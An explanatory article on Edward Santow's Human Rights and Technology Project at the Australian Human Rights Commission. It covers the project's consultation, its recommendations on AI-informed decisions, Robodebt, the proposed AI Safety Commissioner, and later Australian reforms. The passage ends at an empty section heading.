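# Edward Santow and the Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology Project

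## Who Edward Santow is and how the project was run

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer who served as the country's Human Rights Commissioner from August 2016 to 28 July 2021. In that post he led the Human Rights and Technology Project, a three-year inquiry into how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology affect people's rights, and how Australian law should address those effects. The Human Rights and Technology Final Report (the Final Report) was published in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and made 38 recommendations. Its main concern was systems that score, sort and identify people in areas such as policing, social security and banking. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), the press release for the launch, Santow called for a moratorium on some high-risk uses of facial recognition,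 a halt to opaque "black box" AI in decision making, and a new public office, the AI Safety Commissioner.

In a farewell tribute, Rosalind Croucher, the president of the Australian Human Rights Commission, credited her colleague Santow with changing the course of human rights and technology in Australia. How far that is true depends on what governments did with the project's recommendations, which they were free to ignore.

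### What the Commission can and cannot do

The Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission) is an independent body that Parliament set up under a 1986 Act to promote and protect human rights. Much of its daily work is handling complaints about discrimination. In 2019–20, it received 2,307 complaints and held 1,432 conciliations, in which staff try to get the two sides to settle; 70% of those succeeded (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2020). It also made 48 submissions to public inquiries. The Commission needs the court's leave to join a case that raises human rights issues, and can then only present arguments. In one such case, *Plaintiff M47 v Minister for Home Affairs*, it argued that indefinite immigration detention was unlawful. The High Court decided against the detained man on the facts and did not rule on that argument.

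The Commission cannot make law, and it has no general power to rule that a government has breached someone's human rights. Solomon and Andersen (2019) wrote that its power lies in shaming the government into change. A project like Santow's ends with a report to the Attorney-General, who tables it in Parliament, but its recommendations are not binding.

The Commission also had some influence beyond shaming. In April 2020 the federal government launched COVIDSafe, a phone app for tracing contacts of people with COVID-19. Santow met officials before the launch to press for privacy protections, and the Commission then gave detailed comments on the bill that limited what anyone could do with the data. The Commission says several of its suggestions went into the bill. The government needed people to trust the app enough to install it, which presumably gave it a more immediate reason to listen than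 it had with a report on AI in general.

### From a police list to AI

Santow's background was in public law. He had taught administrative, constitutional and human rights law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), and had worked for the Australian Law Reform Commission and a commercial law firm, according to the Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *PIAC welcomes its new CEO, Edward Santow*. In October 2010 he took over the centre, a non-profit that uses court cases and policy work to advance human rights. The federal government chose him in 2016 to replace Tim Wilson as Human Rights Commissioner after Wilson resigned to run for Parliament, according to SBS's *Former Liberal senator among newly appointed discrimination commissioners*. Besides technology, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Former Human Rights Commissioner* page lists refugees and migration, LGBTI issues, counter-terrorism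 and freedom of expression as parts of his job.

Santow (2022) traced how AI entered his work back to the Centre in a speech at the launch of the Human Technology Institute, the university institute he co-founded after leaving office. A child had come to the Centre for help because police kept approaching him at school, in the street, and at home between midnight and 6am, saying they were checking up on him. More children followed, some as young as 12. The lawyers eventually learnt that all of them were on the Suspect Target Management Plan, a list that New South Wales Police drew up with an algorithm trained on the state's criminal justice database. All of these clients had dark skin. Parliament later heard that more than half the children on the list were Aboriginal, in a state where Indigenous people are less than 3% of the population.

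Santow told this story about a decade after the event, while opening an institute devoted to the problem, but there is separate evidence of the racial pattern. *Human Rights Commission*, published in the trade magazine CIO in 2018, cited an analysis in which Aboriginal children under 15 were almost 31 times more likely than white children to be singled out. Neither figure separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the police records behind it. Santow thinks the algorithm reproduced the prejudice already in the records.

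The children knew about the visits, but even their lawyers took time to find out about the list. This would bother any administrative lawyer, because someone who does not know that a system has picked them out cannot ask why or appeal. Much of the Final Report is about this problem.

### The stages of the project

The Commission announced the project in February 2018, according to Global Partners Digital's *GPD inputs into AHRC Consultation on Human Rights and Technology*, and launched it at a conference in Sydney on 24 July. Santow, Farthing and colleagues (2018) set out the background in *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* and asked the public ten questions, with answers due by 2 October. At that point the Commission expected to publish its proposals in early 2019 and finish by early 2020, but it missed both dates by roughly a year.

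Before making its proposals, the Commission wrote a White Paper with the World Economic Forum on whether Australia needed a new organisation to lead on AI governance. It appeared in January 2019, though the Commission's web page for the *Issues Paper* (2018) dates the White Paper 1 February. The proposals followed on 16 December 2019 in a 232-page Discussion Paper, as Global Government Forum reported in *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019). The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Discussion Paper* (2019) aimed to ensure that people use AI in line with human rights law, minimise harm and are accountable for how they use it. A second round of consultation followed, then a technical paper in November 2020 that simulated how bias gets into automated decisions. The Final Report is dated 1 March 2021, and the Attorney-General tabled it in May.

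*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) lists submissions numbered up to 119 for the Issues Paper, 63 for the White Paper and 108 for the Discussion Paper, or about 290 in all, 31 of them confidential. Google, Microsoft and the Commonwealth Bank made submissions, as did unions, legal aid bodies, disability organisations and many private individuals. The Commission also interviewed experts and held roundtables. The Allens Hub's *Hub roundtable discussion with Australian Human Rights Commission on human rights* describes one where lawyers joined people from medicine, social science and computer science to discuss topics ranging from the meaning of privacy to facial recognition.

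In July 2020 a polling firm also surveyed 1,058 adults nationally about automated decisions by the federal government. Of those surveyed, 88% wanted reasons for a decision, 87% supported a right of appeal and 85% wanted to know that the decision was automated. Few people would turn down a right of appeal when asked in the abstract, so these figures are better evidence that support is widespread than that people would give up much for these protections.

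In its 2020–21 annual report, the Australian Human Rights Commission called the project's public consultation the most extensive ever undertaken on human rights and AI, and estimated that Santow had engaged with 25,000 people at events. That claim may well be right, but few such consultations had been held. The Commission's inquiry into sexual harassment at work, which overlapped with the project, drew 448 submissions.

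Some people objected to the choice of participants. CIO reported that the launch conference included speakers from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, academia and government agencies, but only one, Brett Solomon of the digital rights group Access Now, from anything like a civil liberties organisation. Five civil liberties groups later responded jointly to the Discussion Paper. In Liberty Victoria's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, they complained that the Commission had passed over points they had already made, including Indigenous data sovereignty (the claim of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves) and the damage that making and discarding devices does in other countries. Santow's former employer, the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, made a submission largely about disability and homelessness, *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion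 Paper* (2020), in which it asked for enforceable regulation by a well-funded independent body instead of industry self-regulation. The Commission kept a mixture of law and self-regulation, and described its final recommendations as "consensus-driven", although there was clearly no consensus on these points.

The Commission promoted the Final Report with 14 webinars, which reached well over 1,000 people. Santow's term ended about two months after the report was tabled, and in September he took up a professorship at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), as Riotact reported. The timing was awkward for a body that depends on persuasion, because the project's best-known advocate left office just as the government had to decide what to do.

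### Authors, advisers and partners

Santow wrote the Final Report with five Commission staff: Sophie Farthing, John Howell, Katerina Lecchi, Zoe Paleologos and Phoebe Saintilan. Farthing and Paleologos had also drafted the Issues Paper with Santow and Lisa Webber Corr, and Howell and Lecchi had helped with it.

An Expert Reference Group met every quarter, without pay, to advise on strategy, consultation and recommendations, and to review drafts. Its members included:

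- Genevieve Bell, an Australian National University professor and senior fellow at the chip maker Intel
- Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist
- Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW
- Margaret Beazley, at the start of the project the president of the state's Court of Appeal
- Sean Murphy, an accessibility engineer at Cisco

Four partner organisations gave expertise, some money and in-kind support: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis, and UTS. The law firm lent the Commission a staff member. UTS became the education partner in 2018 and, according to UTS's *Case study*, ran workshops, each with more than 30 academics, to produce a single response to the Issues Paper. It also worked with the Commission on short courses about AI in government decisions.

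These roles overlapped. UTS, LexisNexis and Herbert Smith Freehills each had people in the Expert Reference Group, and each also lodged its own submissions. The Commission published all this and said that it alone was responsible for the content. A sceptic might look hardest at research funding, since UTS academics advised on recommendations about money that universities stood to receive. The one recommendation on AI research was that centres of expertise should give priority to explainable systems, and it did not mention new funding. The report's other recommendations would require a lot of both government and business, so there is no obvious sign that the partners won lighter recommendations for themselves.

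### Why rights and not ethics

Many governments and companies were publishing ethics principles for AI in these years. Australia's government released its own in November 2019, and businesses could follow them or not. Santow's team started from human rights law instead. Farthing and colleagues applied it through five principles known by the acronym PANEL, which are easiest to follow with the police list in mind:

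- *Participation*: the people a system affects, here the children's communities, have a say in decisions about it.
- *Accountability*: someone monitors whether police respect rights, and there is a way to enforce them.
- *Non-discrimination and equality*: discrimination law applies to the list as to any other police practice, with particular attention to vulnerable people.
- *Empowerment and capacity building*: a child on the list can understand what is happening and has access to a review or remedy.
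- *Legality*: the law treats these rights as enforceable.

The team paired this with "human rights by design", which means looking for possible breaches and building in protections while a product is still in research and development. Privacy regulators already promoted a similar idea called privacy by design.

The principle of legality separates this approach from voluntary ethics. A company can end up in court for breaking discrimination law, but may suffer some embarrassment for departing from its own ethics principles. Farthing and colleagues accepted that ethical frameworks can complement enforceable rights, but not that they can replace them. Santow told Devex in May 2019 that the first step was to apply existing rules to the new setting, and pointed to how well the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had adapted over 70 years.

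Australia has rather few such rules to apply. It has signed seven core human rights treaties, but a treaty alone does not give Australians grounds to sue. Solomon and Andersen blamed the lack of domestic legal protection for the erosion of privacy in particular. This is probably why the project, which began with existing law, ended up recommending so much new legislation.

The project's recommendations centre on "AI-informed decision making" rather than every use of AI. The term covers decisions in which AI is a material factor and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The second requirement comes from the European Union's data protection law, and would normally cover refusing someone a home loan but not suggesting a film.

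### The four parts, and the one on disability

The Final Report makes 38 recommendations in four parts. Part A has one, that the government's planned Digital Australia Strategy should promote responsible innovation and human rights. Part B has 20 on AI, covering decisions by government and companies, discrimination, facial recognition and privacy. Part C has two, both on the AI Safety Commissioner. Part D has the remaining 15, numbers 24 to 38, on whether people with disability can use websites, phones, connected devices and broadcast media.

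Most of Part D has little to do with AI. The argument for including it is that access to technology is an "enabling right", one people need to exercise other rights. Someone who cannot use a government website may not be able to claim a payment, and the pandemic moved more of daily life online. Good design can make daily life more accessible. At the 2018 launch, Emma Bennison of Blind Citizens Australia described using an app called Aira, through which a remote assistant watched live video from a camera on her glasses, guided her to a café and took her through the menu. She said the freedom had reduced her to tears.

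The proposals on disability access are much more specific than most of those on AI. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) lists them in full. In Recommendation 24, the Commission asked the Attorney-General to write a standard for digital communication technology under the Disability Discrimination Act, which already provides for such standards. In Recommendation 27, it asked Parliament to require free-to-air and subscription television to carry at least 14 hours a week of audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen, rising later to 21. Free-to-air channels would also have to caption everything within five years. In Recommendation 33, it asked NBN Co, the national broadband company, for a cheaper rate for people with disability who are financially vulnerable.

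In Part D, the Commission addressed recommendations to the Attorney-General, NBN Co, state and local governments, the broadcasting regulator, Standards Australia, the agency that runs disability insurance, universities and professional bodies. Any of them could have acted without waiting for the others, but no single minister was accountable for Part D as a whole.

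## Rules for decisions made with AI

Recommendations 2 to 18 of the Final Report would have given some protection to a person refused a welfare payment by a federal agency and to a person refused a home loan by a bank, if software played a material part in the refusal. The welfare applicant would have had much more protection than the loan applicant.

The Commission used "AI" loosely, to cover machine learning and some simple automation. Farthing and colleagues explained that its "material factor" test would exclude a decision that an official only typed up in a word processor built with AI. They chose not to propose a legal definition of AI-informed decision making because they thought it problematic to make legal rights depend on whether a decision involved AI. That view is reasonable, but several of their recommendations do make rights depend on this. A duty to tell people about the use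 of AI requires some test of what counts as AI, and an agency that disliked the duty could argue that its software was a calculator and not AI.

### The welfare applicant

The first protection comes before anyone applies for anything. In Recommendation 2, the Commission asked for a law requiring federal agencies to carry out a human rights impact assessment before using AI to make administrative decisions, which are broadly the decisions officials make about people under legislation. This is a study of whether and how a system could breach people's rights. The agency would have to consult the public, especially the people most likely to feel the effects, and check four things:

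- whether the system complies with Australia's human rights treaties
- whether it automates any part of the decision that calls for discretion
- whether humans can properly review the results
- whether legislation authorises and governs it

Discretion is probably the hardest of these. Software can easily work out a payment from a formula, but deciding whether someone had a good excuse for missing a deadline takes judgment. Farthing and colleagues quoted a judge, Melissa Perry, who feared that governments would replace discretion with fixed rules because rules are easier to automate. Canada already graded government systems by their likely impact and required a human to make the final decision in the riskier grades. The Commission also wanted agencies to examine the riskiest systems most closely, and to go ahead only if confident that a system would not breach rights.

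If a government agency made material use of AI in refusing someone a payment, Recommendation 3 would require it to tell the applicant so and explain how to challenge the decision. In 2019 the Commission had proposed only that people be told about the use of AI, and Digital Industry Group Inc warned that notices without useful information would cause "notice fatigue".

Australian common law gives people no general right to reasons for government decisions, but legislation gives them that right for many federal decisions. The reasons must set out the main findings of fact and the evidence for them. Under Recommendation 6, this right would apply whether or not the agency used AI. An applicant could also ask for a technical explanation of how the system reached the decision, in a form that an expert could check.

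The Commission did not specify what a technical explanation should contain. An explanation might describe the training data, the factors the system used and any tests for bias. Most applicants could understand little of it, but an expert could use it to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. In a consumer law case about the travel site Trivago, the Federal Court similarly relied on four computer scientists to explain how an algorithm chose its recommendations.

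The Commission accepted that certain kinds of AI are difficult or even impossible to explain, and concluded in Recommendation 5 that the government should not use systems that cannot be explained to make administrative decisions. In Recommendation 7, it proposed that an expert body write guidance on how to generate reasons for decisions.

Recommendation 8 would ensure a right to merits review, in which an independent tribunal reconsiders the decision and can replace it with a better one. In a welfare case, for example, the tribunal could grant the payment itself. The Commonwealth Bank and the Actuaries Institute, among others, pointed out that human intervention can add errors as well as remove them, though a tribunal can at least hear evidence that the software never had. Welfare applicants generally already had a right to merits review, so the recommendation would have mattered more in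 other areas.

Courts offer a narrower review of whether the process was lawful, and usually send an unlawful decision back for the agency to make again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a letter that a tax official had produced with a computer program. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a reviewable decision, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion. The third, Justice Kerr, thought the law had to recognise decisions made without that process. If courts apply the majority's view widely, decisions may become harder to challenge in court as agencies automate them more fully.

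### The loan applicant

The bank's customer would also get notice that the bank used AI, under Recommendation 10. The other protections are weaker. Recommendation 9 would only encourage companies to assess the impact on human rights, through the government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles. The customer would get no new right to reasons, although the Privacy Act already requires lenders to give some information when they refuse consumer credit because of a credit report. Under Recommendation 12, research centres should give priority to explainable AI, which might help later customers.

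Recommendation 11 is a rebuttable presumption of liability. A court would presume, for example, that a bank is liable for its lending decisions unless someone shows otherwise, even if the bank left the decision entirely to software bought from another company. The customer could therefore sue the bank without first working out whose fault the error was, and the bank could pursue its supplier separately. Microsoft and others argued that existing law was enough. Farthing and colleagues agreed that it would settle most cases, but wanted the presumption for the ambiguous ones.

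Recommendation 13 is stronger. Suppose the customer suspects the bank of marking down women and sues for discrimination. The court orders the bank to produce material showing how it reached the decision, and the bank replies that its model is too opaque. Under Recommendation 13 this would not be an excuse, and the court could draw an adverse inference, which means treating the missing evidence as a point against the bank. Regulators with power to demand information could do the same. Opaque AI would therefore be a liability for a bank in a dispute, but a customer who knows only that the bank used AI may not have enough information to start one.

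There are good reasons to hold government to stricter rules than business. Officials can make only the decisions the law empowers them to make, while a bank can generally lend to whomever it likes, provided it does not discriminate or break another rule. The Constitution guarantees judicial review of decisions by federal officers. A customer refused a loan can also try another bank, but there is only one federal government to pay welfare. This last reason is weaker if banks buy similar software, because the customer may then get the same answer everywhere.

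The Commission also took the practical objections from business seriously. Explanations can be expensive, especially for small firms, and can reveal trade secrets or other people's personal information.

### The missing ban on "black box" AI

In their overview of the Final Report, Farthing and colleagues wrote that the Commission recommended legislation to prohibit companies from making decisions with "black box" AI, which obscures the reasons for a decision. None of the 38 recommendations contains such a ban. Their separate summary includes a diagram with "No 'black box' AI" under the private sector heading, but the full list of recommendations in the same document has no ban either. The overview also mentions a practical way for people to appeal against companies' decisions to a body that can review them, but no recommendation creates one.

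The Commission's actual proposals are in Chapter 6 of the Final Report. It considered requiring companies to give reasons for their decisions and barring them from making decisions in a way that nobody can scrutinise, but recommended neither as a general rule. Farthing and colleagues called black box AI "unacceptable" in decisions that affect people's rights, but under their remedy, Recommendation 13, a bank could go on refusing loans with a black box and would have a problem only when a court or regulator asked how it worked. The overview may be left over from an earlier draft. Santow's call at the launch for a halt to black box AI went further than his own recommendations on companies.

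There had been a ban in the 2019 Discussion Paper. The main changes between the two documents were:

| Issue | Discussion Paper (2019) | Final Report (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that nobody can explain | A ban | Government should not make them; companies risk an adverse inference |
| Reasons from companies | A possible new legal right | No new right, but research and guidance |
| Failure to give a reasonable explanation | A possible presumption that the decision is unlawful | No such presumption |
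| Liability | Presumed to fall on whoever deploys the system | Presumed to fall on whoever is responsible for the decision |
| Notice that AI was used | Required | Required, with details of how to challenge government decisions |

### How people received the proposals

Most of these changes went in the direction business wanted. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Telstra had opposed the ban, and the latter two said it could inhibit innovation. Some academics also opposed it, including Kimberlee Weatherall and Tiberio Caetano in a joint submission. Two others, Julia Powles and Will Bateman, agreed with the ban in substance but thought it underdeveloped without clear remedies. The Actuaries Institute said that such a rule, if adopted, seemed reasonable for any decision, not just those made with AI. This is a fair point, because a loan officer's judgement can also be quite opaque.

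On the other side, five civil liberties groups, in a joint response, wanted both the ban and the presumption that unexplained decisions are unlawful. The Financial Rights Legal Centre argued that even a duty not to use opaque methods would fall short of a right to reasons. These critics had more reason to be disappointed with the final version.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the Final Report "reasonably moderate", which seems right for its rules for companies. Its rules for government were more demanding, but a law firm's business clients would have had less reason to worry about them.

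There is no sign that the federal government formally responded to the report as a whole, and it lost office a year after the report was tabled. This makes the report's influence hard to trace, because later ministers could adopt or ignore parts of it without giving reasons.

### Softer measures and a simulated electricity company

Recommendations 14 to 17 rely mainly on advice and the government's purchasing power. The Commission wanted a taskforce to promote human rights by design, voluntary standards, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision. It also wanted a tool to help companies assess human rights impacts, a public register of completed assessments, and guidance on human oversight. The proposed AI Safety Commissioner would do much of this work and might also audit the government's own use of AI under Recommendation 4. Recommendation 16, on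 procurement, is probably the strongest of these measures, because a supplier that wants a government contract has to meet its terms.

In Recommendation 18, the Commission asked for money to write guidelines on how discrimination law applies to AI. Its technical paper *Addressing the problem of algorithmic bias* (2020) had already shown why these might be useful. The Commission produced the paper with the consumer group CHOICE, the Consumer Policy Research Centre, the Gradient Institute and CSIRO's Data61.

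The team simulated an electricity retailer that uses AI to decide which customers to offer its products to, and on what terms. Caetano and Simpson-Young, who worked on the paper, explained that they trained the system on fictional historical data. Because the data is fictional, the researchers know what unfairness they put in and can see whether the system reproduces it.

The simulation produced five forms of algorithmic bias, among them:

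- *Different base rates*: the groups really do differ in whatever the system is predicting. One group might, for instance, contain more people who pay their bills late.
- *Historical bias*: the records reflect past unfairness, and the system carries it forward.
- *Label bias*: the outcome in the records is a poor stand-in for what the retailer wants to know, and is more misleading for one group than another.
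- *Under-representation*: the data include too few people from a group for the system to learn much about them.

The researchers tried five kinds of correction: getting more appropriate data, adjusting the data before training, using a more complex model, modifying the AI system, and changing what it predicts. Better data on a neglected group should make predictions about its members more accurate, so the retailer may benefit after paying for the data. But if the groups have different base rates, the predictions may already be accurate, and making the offers more equal will usually reduce accuracy. How much accuracy to give up is a legal and moral question that can't be settled by collecting more data.

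The simulation used invented customers, so it can show how these biases arise but not how common they are among real retailers. Caetano and Simpson-Young also argued that bias is bad for business, because a biased bank loses good customers to its competitors and because governments and consumer groups can more easily detect a consistent pattern. But the bank loses those customers only if its competitors don't share the bias, and detecting the pattern requires someone outside the bank to have enough data.

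### Would the recommendations have stopped Robodebt?

Robodebt was an automated federal scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had declared to the tax office with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. When the two did not match, it treated the difference as evidence of undeclared income and sent a debt notice.

The scheme's central error was that it often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. It did this because the tax office held annual figures, while welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no income and properly claimed benefits.

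In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund $721 million to 373,000 people for 470,000 debts. It later agreed to pay another $112 million in compensation and to drop $398 million in debts that it had wrongly raised.

The scheme ended before Santow's team finished its work, and they used it as a case study. Of their recommendations, the impact assessment was the most likely to have exposed the scheme's flaws. Officials who assessed it honestly would have found that no legislation authorised it, and consultation with welfare recipients would have quickly turned up people with irregular earnings. But the responsible department had legal advice as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful. Officials who could disregard that advice could also have written themselves a favourable assessment, although public consultation would have made this more awkward.

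A technical explanation might also have helped, since an expert could have found the averaging in a few minutes. Telling people that a computer was involved would have helped less. They already knew that they had a debt they did not recognise, and they needed to know how the agency had calculated it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had told the department to make its letters clearer.

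The prohibition on unexplainable decisions would not have stopped Robodebt, because its decisions could be explained. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee noted that automated decisions range from applying a formula to machine learning, and need not involve AI. Robodebt applied a formula. The Commission's broad use of "AI" would have covered it, but a narrower legal definition might not have.

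A right to merits review would not have stopped it either, since recipients already had one. Tribunal members rejected the averaging method in several cases from 2017, but each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the department kept pursuing the rest. None of the recommendations addressed the burden of proof, even though much of the harm came from making people disprove debts with years-old payslips.

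### What is law by late 2026

Parliament followed Recommendation 21 most closely. The Commission had asked for a statutory tort for serious invasion of privacy, a wrong created by legislation for which the victim can sue. Parliament created one in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, and the tort took effect on 10 June 2025. It covers intentional or reckless invasions, either by intruding into someone's private space or by misusing their information. The Commission had wanted it to cover negligence too.

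The Final Report deserves little credit for the privacy tort. Law reform commissions had recommended such a tort in New South Wales in 2009, in Victoria in 2010 and nationally in 2014, and the competition regulator backed it in 2019. Farthing and colleagues cited all of them. The legislation uses the two categories that the national commission proposed in 2014. The tort would do little for the welfare or loan applicant, because refusing someone money is not in itself an invasion of privacy.

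The same Act gives them a weak form of notice. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to put key details of their automated decision making in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The duty starts on 10 December 2026 and applies to government agencies and companies, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on how to apply the duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) and planned to publish guidance by September.

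The duty to disclose automated decision-making in a privacy policy falls well short of recommendations 3 and 10, which would require an agency or bank to tell each person about the use of AI in their own case. A loan applicant who reads the policy will be able to learn that the bank automates some decisions, but the duty does not entitle them to reasons for their own refusal.

For the welfare applicant, the more important promise came out of the Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear ways to seek review, and a body to monitor and audit them. Santow's team had proposed something similar two years earlier, but the inquiry could have reached the same recommendations from Robodebt alone.

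The government agreed in 2023 to consider such a framework, and consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorised automated decisions, with very uneven safeguards. Industry did not seem to be blocking reform. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), the AIIA, the technology industry's association, called the consultation a critical chance to act on the Royal Commission's recommendations. The Human Technology Institute, which Santow co-founded, contributed *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (2025). Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* reported that experts thought the plan lacked groundwork and ambition.

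Progress since then has been slow. In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department was still "considering" a framework, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Almost a year later, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, as Pollock reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). The framework was one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

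Practice inside government has changed somewhat more. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, now advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. This is close to one part of Recommendation 2, but the Ombudsman had given much the same advice in 2019. The OPC's guidance also does not ensure that anyone first assesses the system's effect on human rights.

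On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill for a mandatory framework, described in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), and complained that the framework recommended in 2023 still did not exist. Bills from independents rarely pass in Australia without government support, so the Attorney-General's version is more likely to become law.

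## The proposed AI Safety Commissioner and what Australia built instead

The Commission intended the AI Safety Commissioner to have a role in seven of its recommendations on decision making, but the government never created the office. It set up an AI Safety Institute inside the industry department, and in November 2026 it promised a regulator for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

### From responsible innovation to safety

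The idea goes back to *Artificial Intelligence*, a White Paper of January 2019 in which Santow, Nicholas Davis, Farthing and a fourth author asked whether Australia needed a "Responsible Innovation Organisation". The organisation could be a new body or an added role for an existing one, and it would both encourage the use of AI and protect people from it. Davis, who signed the foreword with Santow, worked for the World Economic Forum.

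Much of their case was economic. They cited a consultancy's estimate that automation could add $2.2 trillion to Australia's output between 2017 and 2030, and noted that only 9% of its listed companies were making sustained investments in AI, compared with 20% in the United States. They also argued that companies that tested their software for bias before release would be less likely to have to withdraw it later, and that a common Australian benchmark might help firms sell abroad. They expected the business case for the organisation to depend on how much it could speed up AI adoption. But the $2.2 trillion estimate covered automation in general and depended on workers moving to more productive jobs, so it is weak evidence for what one new public body could achieve.

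Davis and colleagues were less definite about the organisation's powers, and listed some possibilities without endorsing any. The organisation might fine companies, certify their products, write codes of ethics, or compel companies to hand over documents, as the competition regulator can. It might also hear complaints from people harmed by decisions made with AI, and order a remedy. This last power would probably have been the most useful for someone refused a loan, but the Commission did not include it among the functions it recommended two years later.

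Some respondents to the White Paper doubted that one body could both promote innovation and protect rights. Farthing and colleagues listed among them the privacy specialists Graham Greenleaf, Roger Clarke and David Lindsay, the Allens Hub, a technology law centre at UNSW, and Julia Powles with three co-authors. Officials who have to show each year that more companies are using AI have a reason not to examine a popular product too closely. Greenleaf, Clarke and Lindsay did see a need for an expert body to advise the government, so they seem to have objected more to the double role than to the body itself. KPMG Australia and UTS, however, saw nothing unusual in giving both jobs to one organisation.

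By the December 2019 Discussion Paper, the Responsible Innovation Organisation had become the AI Safety Commissioner. In the Final Report, the Commission limited the office to safety and human rights, mainly because it thought plenty of companies already promoted innovation for profit, while far fewer bodies protected the rights of people affected by AI. The Digital Australia Strategy would cover innovation instead.

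The Commission did not concede that protecting rights conflicts with supporting innovation. Farthing and colleagues argued that protecting rights well tends to help innovation, because it gives investors stable rules and makes the public more willing to trust AI. That may be true, but they offered little evidence for it, and the case for a narrower remit does not depend on it.

### The design of the office

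Recommendation 22 would give the Commissioner four functions:

- working with existing regulators to build their technical knowledge of AI
- monitoring and investigating trends in how people use AI, especially where rights are most at risk
- giving policy makers independent advice on AI and human rights
- issuing guidance to government and companies on how to comply with the law and with ethical requirements

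Under Recommendation 23, the Commissioner would be independent of the government, have a legislated mandate, and be required to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people. The government would provide all or most of the funding. The Commission was open to some income from industry, with protections against conflicts of interest, and Responsible Technology Australia suggested an industry levy. The Commission asked for "adequate" resources but did not specify an amount.

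An advisory council would bring in other expertise. Farthing and colleagues suggested members from the competition, privacy and online safety regulators, the industry department and the national science agency CSIRO, along with the Chief Scientist and the Australian Statistician. Their list included only public bodies and officials, which is odd because they also reported that many people saw the new office as a chance for civil society to have more influence on AI policy.

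The Australian Human Rights Commission did not mind whether the AI Safety Commissioner had a separate organisation or joined an existing one. The eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harms, had a separate office but borrowed staff from the communications regulator. The National Children's Commissioner sits within the Commission. The Commonwealth Bank was among those that preferred an existing body. The Commission was itself an obvious candidate, so it was probably wise to leave the choice to a public consultation run by the Attorney-General's Department.

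### Why the Commissioner would not regulate AI

The Commission did not want the new office, or any other, to become the single regulator of AI. Farthing and colleagues described AI as a cluster of technologies with almost unlimited uses, only some of which affect human rights. They thought the law should regulate those uses in their own settings, and gave bank lending as an example.

Banks increasingly use AI to judge whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan, but the rules on lending and discrimination still apply. A financial regulator already knows those rules and the banks, while a general AI regulator would have to learn about lending, medicine, policing and every other field where AI is used. The financial regulator may not have staff who can tell whether a credit model works properly, so the Commissioner would train the regulator's staff in how lenders use AI and where problems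 are most likely to arise. The privacy regulator told the Commission that regulators needed this sort of technical help, and that one central body could supply it.

This argument works well for credit models that banks build or buy, but less well where many organisations rely on one general-purpose model. If a bank, a hospital and a welfare agency all use software built on the same model, a flaw in it may affect all of them, and none of their usual regulators is responsible for the company that made the model. This was a smaller problem in early 2021 than it is now. The argument also assumes that existing regulators, once trained, have the money and the will to enforce their own rules.

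### The dispute over powers

Several organisations wanted the Commissioner to have more power. The NSW Bar Association suggested that the office should perhaps be able to enforce the law. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted it to audit systems for bias and to have the power to ban them or impose fines.

The Digital Industry Group, which represents companies including Google and Facebook, was wary of creating any new regulator. It argued that most problems come from the way a particular sector applies AI. It also feared that close monitoring of algorithms could expose commercially sensitive information, which might deter companies from investing in Australia.

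The Commission settled on a power to investigate or audit AI, including algorithms, "in some circumstances". Farthing and colleagues expected the Commissioner to use it sparingly, and to get most information from public sources or by cooperation. They thought some compulsion was necessary because much of the research takes place inside companies that strictly limit what they disclose. The UK's Information Commissioner already had a similar power. The Commissioner would not impose fines or bans, because enforcement would stay with existing regulators.

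The Commission largely agreed with the technology companies about a new regulator, and for much the same reason. It did not directly answer their point about trade secrets. But an official can inspect an algorithm without publishing it, and the competition regulator already compels companies to produce documents. The risk to trade secrets seems to justify strict confidentiality rules more than withholding the power.

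The text of Recommendation 22 also omits the power to audit, which appears in the chapter explaining the recommendation. The text mentions only investigating "developments and trends", so a government could have adopted it word for word and appointed a Commissioner with no right to inspect any company's system.

### The mandatory guardrails

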